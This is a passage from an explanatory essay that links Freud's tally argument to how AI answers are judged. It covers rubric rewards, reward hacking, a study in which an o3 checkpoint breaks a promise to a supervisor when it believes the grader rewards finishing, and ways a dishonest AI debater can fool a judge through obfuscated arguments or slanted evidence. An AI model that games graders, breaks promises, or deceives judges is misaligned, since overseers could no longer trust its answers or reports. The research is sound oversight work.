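3. Some patients make a lasting recovery after psychoanalysis.
4. Therefore, those patients gained correct insight, and the interpretations that led them to it were true.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Freud needed such an argument because critics said analysts persuade patients to accept their theories. If false interpretations could never cure anyone, a cure would show that the analyst had done more than persuade.

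Grünbaum's main objection is that the second premise is false. Some people recover from neurosis without treatment, as Freud later accepted, and others recover in therapies that offer no psychoanalytic insight. The 2022 study of patients' tests cites evidence that established therapies for the same disorder are about equally effective, whatever theory they are based on. If therapists with incompatible explanations help similar numbers of patients, improvement cannot show whose explanation is correct.

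Without the second premise, suggestion becomes a serious problem again. The improvement may also be a placebo effect in Grünbaum's sense, meaning that it comes from something the theory doesn't credit, such as attention, hope or a trusted listener. In the 1988 study, the alliance correlated 0.36 with residual gain, not far below the 0.44 for accuracy. *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (2022) explains that if something other than insight accounts for the success of psychoanalysis, that success supports neither the claim that repressed desires cause disorders nor the claim that insight cures them.

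Freud answered the charge of suggestion by arguing that analysis, unlike other treatments, examines and dissolves the patient's attachment to the therapist, so any improvement that depended on that attachment should disappear. But patients may keep believing what an analyst told them long after the attachment has faded. The analyst also judges whether it has dissolved.

Another defense draws on Freud's early work with Josef Breuer. They reported that each symptom disappeared when the patient recalled the event behind it and expressed the feeling that went with it. This is better evidence than overall improvement because it links a specific explanation to a specific change, and general encouragement would not obviously remove symptoms one at a time. Grünbaum answered that expectations can be just as specific. If a patient and doctor both expect that recalling an event will cure a cough, the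 cough may stop because they expect it to.

Philosophers also disagree about what Freud was claiming. *Freud's ‘Tally’ Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy* (2022) reads the tally argument as a claim about what should follow if the psychoanalytic explanation of successful therapy is correct, and grants that Freud never established that these consequences hold. It credits the argument with separating the question of whether a therapy works from the question of whether its explanation of why it works is right, which researchers often confuse. Grünbaum thought the argument showed that Freud was a sophisticated methodologist. Derksen (2022) disputes this in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*

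Improvement, like agreement, is weak evidence that an interpretation is true if it is almost as common after false interpretations. Suppose the claim about the job has the 30% starting probability used earlier, and 60% of users feel better after a true explanation and 50% after a false one. If the user then feels better, the probability that the explanation is true rises only to 34%. If false explanations never helped, as Freud's second premise requires, it would rise to 100%.

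### Improvement as a reward

A company could ask users how they feel a month after a conversation and train its chatbot on the answers. This would avoid some of the faults of an immediate thumbs-up, since the effect of flattery may have worn off by then. But people often seek help when they feel worst, so many would feel better a month later whatever the chatbot had said. The company could account for this by randomly giving users different explanations and comparing the results.

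Even then, the training would favor explanations that help, and a false explanation can help. Suppose the user left their job because the work bored them, but the chatbot tells them they fear comparison. They stop checking how their colleagues are doing and feel calmer, because the advice they drew from the false explanation was good. A true explanation can also make someone feel worse, for instance if they left because they were bad at the job. A chatbot trained on improvement would learn to avoid telling them so.

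Improvement is more informative when competing explanations predict different results. If the user left because of the comparisons, they should last longer in a similar job without a sales ranking. If they left out of boredom, removing the ranking should make little difference, but more varied work should help. An overseer would have to write down both predictions before the user changes jobs. Even then, one new job would be weak evidence.

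## Rubrics for AI answers and rating scales for therapists

An overseer can judge an AI's reply against a rubric, or weighted checklist. This is faster than waiting a month to learn whether users feel better, and that result wouldn't show which part of the reply helped. Psychotherapy researchers similarly rate recorded sessions on a scale. Both methods check for features that experts or AI models associate with good work, in place of checking against the truth.

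### From checklist to reward

Anthropic introduced an early form of the idea, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of principles. A model then used such principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices supplied the reward for further training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these principles were the same for every task, whereas developers now often use separate criteria for each prompt.

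Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the newer method, which works as follows:

1. A language model writes a rubric for each prompt, usually with a reference answer in front of it. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria.
2. It labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers turn these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall is a likely mistake, and an answer earns the credit by avoiding it.
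3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
4. Another model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. The weighted share of criteria met becomes the answer's reward, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

With k criteria, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known solution, this is the same as training on verifiable rewards.

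Suppose the user in the job example has complained about a weekly sales ranking and repetitive work, but has never mentioned being compared with a brother. The table shows scores for the AI's original sentence and for this more careful reply: "You said the ranking made you dread Mondays, so you may have left partly because you feared being compared with a colleague. You also called the work repetitive, so it could have been boredom."

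| Criterion | Weight | Original sentence | Careful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason for the resignation | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites something the user said | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Presents the reason as a possibility | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Offers another explanation | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Avoids asserting events the user has not mentioned | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Asks what the user thinks | 0.3 | No | No |
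| **Reward** | 4.6 in total | **0.22** | **0.93** |

The careful reply is better and less likely to plant a memory. But neither reward would change if the user had actually left because the commute had doubled.

A rubric can do more when someone has the answer. One science rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' paper requires the reply to say that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, a claim taken from the reference answer. Mistakes can also get into a rubric. The question asked about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the same rubric gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers work.

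Gunjal and colleagues compared their method with training on a judge's direct rating of each answer from 1 to 10. In their best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating; the weighted sum did slightly less well. The best version scored up to 31% higher than direct rating, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench result needs some caution because the same small model judged answers during training and graded the test. The multiple-choice questions have known answers, so the smaller gain there is firmer evidence of real improvement.

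The reference answers also mattered. In a separate comparison on 1,000 of the health conversations, training on direct ratings produced a score of 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer. Training with a rubric written without a reference produced 32.0%. A rubric based on a reference raised the score to 35.9%, about as good as one written by people. There is no reference answer for the resignation.

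*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics written by a model instead of by people. The model in training writes eight answers to a question. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one answer and writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe it. A separate judge then scores each of the eight answers by the share of criteria it meets. Training this way improved the models' HealthBench scores by up to 30% in relative terms, and for two of the three models the self-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics.

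The method relies on the eight answers having different faults. On mathematics problems, where the researchers could check, the combined answer differed from the majority answer on 5–7% of questions and was right in more than 80% of those cases. Answers about the resignation might share a fault. If most of them gave fear of comparison as the reason, the combined answer probably would too. One of the criteria might then require the reply to mention that fear, and training would reward the model for repeating its own first guess.

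### Training hard against a rubric

A rubric that works well for grading a fixed set of answers may fail once a model trains on it long enough. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company graded the same answers to a separate set of health questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's kept rising, eventually to 72%. Developers who saw only the cheap judge's scores would have thought the model was still improving.

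A constant difference in strictness between two judges would not make one judge's score fall while the other's rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed. They found that late in training the answers became more alike and more template-like, which fits the view that the model had learned shortcuts.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two causes of such failures. The first is that the judge misapplies the rubric. To measure this, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint and calculated the share of these credits that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, the share rose from 39% to 65% over training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Judges often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part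 criterion, or credited a point that the answer had never stated. In the resignation example, a judge could make this last mistake by assuming that a reply relies on the sales ranking when the reply never mentions it.

The other cause is the rubric itself. The panel of three models compared the medical model's answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less factually correct.

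Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Their evidence is a correlation, and the AI models on the panel may share faults. Still, the rubric for the resignation has the same imbalance. A reply such as "I can't tell why you left. What do you think mattered most?" meets only the last two criteria and earns 0.26. Training on this rubric would teach a model to speculate, even when the conversation gave it almost no evidence.

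Researchers can see a model exploit a judge most clearly when they create the judge's weakness themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. After training on health questions with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

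The model also tended to learn to earn a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers. This is a concern for interpretations because thoughtful replies about someone's life may mention childhood more often than careless ones. The model could therefore learn a judge's slight preference for childhood explanations early in training, and this would be hard to notice because the replies that showed it would often be good.

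Several remedies help somewhat. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut always worked. When half the criteria were ignored, the stronger judge's score on science questions fell about 16 points from its peak, instead of 21.5. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, introduced criteria one at a time and had the judge compare pairs of answers. Their model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins.

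In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a program check as many criteria as possible. A model first extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program then compares the two. Their tasks involve images, but a program could also check whether words that a reply attributes to the user appear in the conversation, or whether a date in the reply matches an employment record. A judge would still have to score the claim about motive, and none of these remedies gives the judge any new information about it.

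### Learning what the grader wants

A model can exploit a judge's weakness without representing the judge, because training reinforced whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for *reward-seeking*, defined as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike.

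To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a programming task in which they could either finish the job or keep an explicit promise to a supervisor.

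The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions were also more likely to follow the grader's preferred programming style when it conflicted with what users or developers preferred, though the trend varied by evaluation.

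The percentages show that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. They don't measure how often released models break promises, because the tests used intermediate versions of an older model with deliberately planted beliefs. A reward-seeking model may offer tentative interpretations only because it expects a grader to favor them. If it came to believe that graders like childhood explanations, it might give one even when the user's own words pointed to boredom.

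### Rating scales for therapists

Psychotherapy researchers developed rating scales partly because a trial of a therapy means little if the therapists did something else. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *adherence*, how far therapists use the prescribed methods, from *competence*, how skillfully they use them. *Integrity* combines the two and also requires the treatment to remain distinct from other therapies.

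The Cognitive Therapy Scale, also called the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, measures competence in cognitive behavioral therapy. An expert listens to a whole session and scores the therapist from 0 to 6 on each of 11 items, such as setting an agenda and using homework. Trials usually require a total of at least 40 out of 66. *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial* describes a revised version with 12 items, whose average scores correspond to levels from "incompetent" to "expert".

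The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code is used to rate a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Coders usually listen to a 20-minute segment, rate qualities such as empathy from 1 to 5, and count particular kinds of statement. One kind is the complex reflection, in which the counselor repeats what the client said but adds meaning to it. For example, a counselor might say "You're tired of the ranking" to a client who has only complained about Mondays. This is close to an interpretation, and counselors score better when a higher share of their reflections are complex. The coders have only the recording, so they cannot check whether the added meaning is right.

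Raters agree fairly well on therapists' total scores, but they can agree much less on single items. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, trained raters scored the same 15 sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale with a reliability of 0.61, and they agreed on whether the therapist had passed in 93% of the sessions. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence* reports good agreement on the total for a related scale, but a reliability of only 0.25 for whether therapists checked the patient's mood and 0.12 for how well they summarized. So a total score can be reliable even when some of its items are not. This matters more for an AI model in training than for a therapist, because the model can learn to exploit the weakest criterion.

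In *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* (Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues, 2022), experienced therapists rated 15-minute samples on only four items. Their ratings matched earlier expert ratings on the full scale with a reliability of 0.71 to 0.88. This agreement is convenient for researchers, but it may mean that raters form a general impression of a therapist and let it influence every item.

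Scores on the scales have predicted poorly whether patients improve. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined the available studies and found average correlations with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither significantly different from zero. The results varied so much between studies that Webb and colleagues advised caution about the averages. For example, competence correlated 0.28 with outcome in the five studies of depression. But *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* cites a later study of 43 therapists and 1,247 patients in routine care that found no link.

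The update by Power and colleagues covered 62 studies. Adherence still did not predict outcome. Competence correlated 0.17 with outcome, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between patients, but only in studies that ignored which patients shared a therapist. This seriously limits the finding because some therapists get better results for reasons unrelated to technique, such as warmth, and raters may also judge those therapists more competent. Integrity had small correlations with outcome, 0.15 and 0.23 in the two kinds of study, although the second figure rests on weak evidence.

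Technique may still matter despite these low correlations. Therapists in trials usually had to meet a minimum standard, so the studies include few bad ones. A good therapist may also depart from the manual when a patient isn't responding, which would make adherence look harmful. But a developer who rewarded a chatbot for scoring well on such a scale could not assume that its users would get better, let alone that its interpretations would be true.

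### How researchers evaluate AI counselors

Researchers have evaluated AI counselors with expert ratings, AI judges and randomized trials. For CounselBench, a 2025 benchmark, 100 mental health professionals completed 2,000 evaluations of answers to questions posted online. The answers came from GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and human therapists who had replied online. The professionals rated overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency, toxicity and whether an answer gave unauthorized medical advice. They often rated the models above the online therapists but also flagged safety problems, especially unauthorized medical advice.

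Factual consistency means agreement with established clinical knowledge, though the name suggests a test of truth. The professionals could reject an answer that misdescribed depression. But if an answer told someone that they stayed in a bad marriage because they feared ending up like their mother, the professionals could check that claim only against the posted question.

CounselBench also had AI models judge the same answers. The AI judges consistently rated the models' answers higher than the professionals did and missed safety problems that the professionals had flagged. Mahmoud and colleagues report a better result for their panel of newer models on medical and science answers, where each model agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. But the panel decided whether an answer met a stated criterion, which is easier than noticing a danger that no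 criterion mentions. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with clinicians would still be only as good as the clinicians, who also do not know why the user left.

Randomized trials measure symptoms. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used the chatbot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Among the users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. Their scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by about 6 points, but the waiting group's scores also fell by 2 to 3 points, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The trial is good evidence that access to the chatbot helped. Because the waiting group received nothing in the meantime, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from what the chatbot said and how much from attention or the expectation of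 help.

Another 2025 trial compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapy for 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones in Ukraine. Anxiety fell by 30–35% in the chatbot group and by 45–50% in the group that saw a therapist three times a week. This comparison is more demanding, but the two groups received very different amounts of attention, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the quality of the advice.

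None of these evaluations tested whether what the AI said about a client was true. A trial could test some of these claims by extracting each statement a chatbot made about a participant's past and, with permission, comparing it with dated messages or interviews with relatives. Researchers could also count the statements that were impossible to check, which would show how much of the chatbot's counseling consists of claims like the one about the job.

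### What a rubric can score in an interpretation

A judge can tell from the text whether an interpretation is tentative, cites evidence and offers alternatives. These features are worth rewarding because they help users reject wrong explanations. But the judge cannot fully score any of them without knowing more about the user's life.

A judge scoring an answer for tentative wording can see that the AI wrote "may", but not whether "may" conveys the right degree of confidence. If an AI calls its explanations about 70% likely, about 70% of them should be true, and measuring that requires a set of cases with known answers. A model that adds "perhaps" to every sentence would satisfy the criterion even if it could not estimate its own accuracy.

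Cited evidence is easier to check. A program can confirm that the user complained about the sales ranking, and a judge can look for anything in the conversation that contradicts the explanation. If the user mentioned resigning a month before the colleague arrived, a rubric with a criterion for contradictions could catch the error. But it would miss false interpretations that are consistent with everything the user said, and a model trained on the rubric would learn to produce those.

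A judge can also count the alternative explanations in an answer and dismiss silly ones, but it cannot tell whether the true reason is among them. For example, if someone left a job because of the commute, an answer that carefully compares rivalry and boredom as reasons will help them little.

Developers could use the previously suggested set of resignations with known reasons to measure how much a rubric's score depends on form. For each resignation, they could write a true and a false explanation with the same hedges and the same number of citations and alternatives. If the false explanations earned about the same scores as the true ones, a high score for the sentence about the job would show only that the AI had expressed its guess carefully.

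## AI debate and breaking a claim into parts

A judge who scores an answer against a rubric has to find its faults unaided. In AI debate, a second AI looks for them, because it wins if it persuades the judge that the first AI is wrong. The judge can then concentrate on the point where the two AIs still disagree, which may be much easier to assess than the whole answer.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to debate each other before a human judge. Two AIs receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then picks as the winner the one that said the most useful true thing. The two AIs can be copies of the same model, which learns by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening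 answer.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind.

Each AI attacks the point on which the other's answer most depends, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the average temperature. The debate therefore follows one line through an enormous number of possible arguments. An AI debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win, but people in debating contests lose marks for leaving points unanswered, which encourages debaters to make as many points as they can.

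The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both AIs is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### What the judge has to get right

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. One example in the 2018 paper is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first number is right, so Bob points to the second half. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again picks the part with the wrong count. After about seven rounds, Alice is left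 claiming that a single number, such as 99, is prime, and the judge can show that it isn't by dividing it by three. The judge only has to check some additions and one number. A range up to a billion would take about thirty rounds.

The same approach works for many other problems. A judge who can do only quick calculations can answer some questions directly and check proposed solutions to many harder ones, such as sudoku puzzles. Irving and colleagues show that the same judge could settle any problem in a much larger class, called PSPACE, by judging a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

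The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge always decides the final point correctly. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates with real models and people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the first assumption with protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

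The assumption about the judge is harder to relax. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. This does no harm when the final question is whether 99 is prime, because anyone can do the division. When the final question is why someone resigned, a perfect debate would reveal only what the judge would have concluded after considering every argument, and the judge's opinion on the last disputed point would stand in for the truth.

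Irving has made a similar point in online comments. Debate is a shortcut for a much larger computation, in which people would examine every branch of the argument and combine the results. If people's judgments are systematically biased, the full computation can give the wrong answer, and debate will reproduce that answer if it is a faithful shortcut. Irving's example is that people love to be optimistic about whether new AI safety schemes will work. Some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but Irving calls this a big issue that needs more research.

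Debate also fails if nobody ever reveals the deciding fact. Irving and colleagues observe that two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden.

### Amplification and recursive reward modeling

Two related methods also build a hard judgment out of easier ones, but without an opponent. In *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person who can't answer a question divides it into smaller ones. A model answers these, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it better at answering the smaller questions in the next round. In the resignation example, the person might ask when the user first looked for other work, what they complained about most, and whether the complaints changed after the colleague arrived.

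In amplification, the person must think of the right questions. If nobody asks about the commute, amplification will miss it, whereas in a debate Bob has an incentive to bring it up. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage of debate when there are too many possible questions for a person to choose well. They add that amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained the question-asking model to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

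*Recursive reward modeling*, which Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, uses AI helpers to support the person who gives the reward. Someone rating a long novel, for example, could have one helper summarize the plot and another check whether the characters stay consistent. The person's ratings then train the model that writes novels. Developers train each helper on a task that people can judge alone or with simpler helpers.

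Both methods assume that good judgments of the parts add up to a good judgment of the whole, but small errors in the parts can make the whole unreliable. If a conclusion depends on ten answers, each independently right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

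A part can also be as hard to judge as the whole. Splitting "Why did they leave?" into "Did fear contribute?" and "Did boredom contribute?" produces shorter questions, but the person judging has no better way to answer them.

### Experiments with hidden answers

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the two debaters saw the whole image. The honest debater named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter. With six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

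Requiring the liar to name a digit in advance helped the honest debater. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. A debater who argues about a motive should likewise have to commit to one at the start. Otherwise, the debater can switch from "fear of comparison" to "resentment of the manager" as soon as the evidence goes against the first.

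Successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, which kept the honest debater from pointing to a blank space where an 8 would have a line. Someone who disputes an interpretation has a similar difficulty, because they cannot quote a message about the colleague that the user never wrote.

In an informal version played by people, the debaters argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could show the judge a single pixel. If the honest debater pointed out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then the pixels above or below it should also have been green. Lying proved extremely difficult because each lie had to fit facts that the other debater could bring up.

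Researchers have since tested debate in ordinary language. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, people debated questions about short stories that the judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. According to Zhang and colleagues, many consultancy errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

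Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. With neither the story nor the arguments, they were right 60% and 48% of the time, respectively. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This is encouraging because training on human approval can make judges less accurate, as in the earlier experiment with misleading answers.

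Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about images. The judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. They were also more accurate with debate than alone on reading tasks, where the debaters had a text that the judges did not. Results were mixed on tasks where the judges had the same information as the debaters but were less capable.

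All three studies used a form of sandwiching, because the researchers had the correct answers and withheld them from the judges. Irving and colleagues had proposed using debaters who knew more than the judge as a substitute for AIs that thought better than people, which they could not yet find. In most of the reading experiments, an honest debater could win by quoting the right passage. These results are good evidence that debate helps a judge who lacks information, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps with a question whose answer is not in any passage.

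Studies of AI debate on contested claims have so far used claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had AIs debate claims about COVID-19 and climate change in front of judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. The judges were more accurate after debates than after consulting a single AI, by up to about 10 percentage points. This addresses the worry that judges will just stick to their prior beliefs. But the claims were contested only among the public, so the researchers could score the verdicts against established science.

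Other recent results are less favorable. Zhang and colleagues had one AI model challenge another's answers to very difficult exam questions. The answers left unrevised were more accurate than the rest for some combinations of task and models but not for others. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, which describes an ongoing project, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) report that debate gave an AI judge little or no help in spotting sabotaged research code.

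### Arguments too long to refute

The prime-counting example assumes that Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving explained how this assumption fails. Irving had hired the researcher Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between people about physics problems, before judges who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and managed to stop all but one by changing the rules.

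The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained an error, and neither debater knew where the error was. The honest debater could say only that the argument seemed muddled, and the dishonest one would reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

A variation on the earlier example shows how this can happen even in mathematics. Alice claims that a certain number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. She argues that it has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and offers to split either half again. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its divisors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. So Bob has to guess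 which half to challenge, and after many guesses he will almost certainly end up at a number that is not a divisor. The judge could run Bob's test in this case, but there is no equivalent test for most long arguments about physics, let alone about people.

An obfuscated argument removes the main benefit of having an opponent. Zhang and colleagues consider a reviewer who looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking one randomly chosen requirement at a time. If only one of 1,000 requirements fails, a single check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. A debater who knows where the conflict is can point to it immediately, but in an obfuscated argument, the honest debater has no better chance of finding the flaw than the random reviewer.

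In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed *prover–estimator debate*, which is designed so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

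The estimator can show that the prover's argument is weak without saying where it goes wrong. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. The estimator suspects an error but cannot locate it, so it gives each step a 99.9% probability. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right. The prover may object that a particular step is certain, but raising one probability from 99.9% to 100% barely changes the result.

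*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) summarizes the theoretical result that, under certain assumptions about stability, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. An argument is stable if its conclusion does not depend on very small differences in the probabilities. A correct proof with 1,000 essential steps is not stable, so the protocol may reject it along with the obfuscated arguments. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence is more likely to be stable, because its conclusion can survive the loss of one.

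In the online comments, Irving adds that the first debater must know how to answer the smaller claims correctly, and that the two AIs must have similar abilities, ideally because they are the same model. If their abilities differ, the stronger one may find arguments that the weaker one cannot handle. In the interview, Irving said that researchers still have no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

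Experiments have done little to settle the matter. Irving thinks most since Barnes's have been too weak to detect the problem. A short debate about a short story gives a dishonest debater little room to hide an error, and current models lose accuracy after a few rounds of argument, whereas people can exchange dozens of points over several hours.

The condition that the first debater knows the answers is a serious obstacle for claims about motives. An AI that has read all of the user's messages may be able to say when the user started looking for work, but it probably does not know whether they would have stayed if the colleague had not come.

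### True evidence with a slant

Even a debate that ends in the right verdict can mislead the judge about something else. In an example from Holland and colleagues, two AIs debate whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and the AI that says so wins with true evidence. But from the many true facts available, it picks those that hint that poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe but may also blame the maintenance crew, although nobody argued that point or had a chance to answer it.

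To study this mathematically, Holland and colleagues used a version of debate in which one AI reports a probability at each step and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. A dishonest debater can shift every report in the same direction by too little to justify a challenge. This hardly affects its chance of winning, but the information the shifts carry about the hidden message grows with the number of rounds.

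Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which lets the opponent challenge the average error over many recent rounds. Averaging exposes a steady slant because random errors tend to cancel out. In their model, a debater who reports honestly and has the correct answer then wins at least 60% of the time, and one whose slant is large enough for the new check to detect wins less than 1%. The check gives the judge more work. It also requires independent samples of the right probability at each step, so it could not be used for claims about motives. The results concern the information in the transcript, and Holland and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the hint.

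A debater can mislead the judge by choosing which genuine evidence to show. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are debating only whether the user resigned before the colleague arrived. Alice could prove the date with the resignation letter, or with a message from the same day in which the user also complains about their father. Both are genuine and show the correct date. But if Alice always chooses messages that mention the family, the judge may conclude that the family had something to do with the resignation. Bob can't accuse Alice of lying, and the rules give him little reason to object to evidence for a date that both accept.

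### The debate between Irving and Yudkowsky

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can solve such problems for AI systems far more capable than people. In August 2026, Irving, by then chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, debated the subject for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the debate, which began with each speaker naming beliefs he expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align AI systems that capable, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

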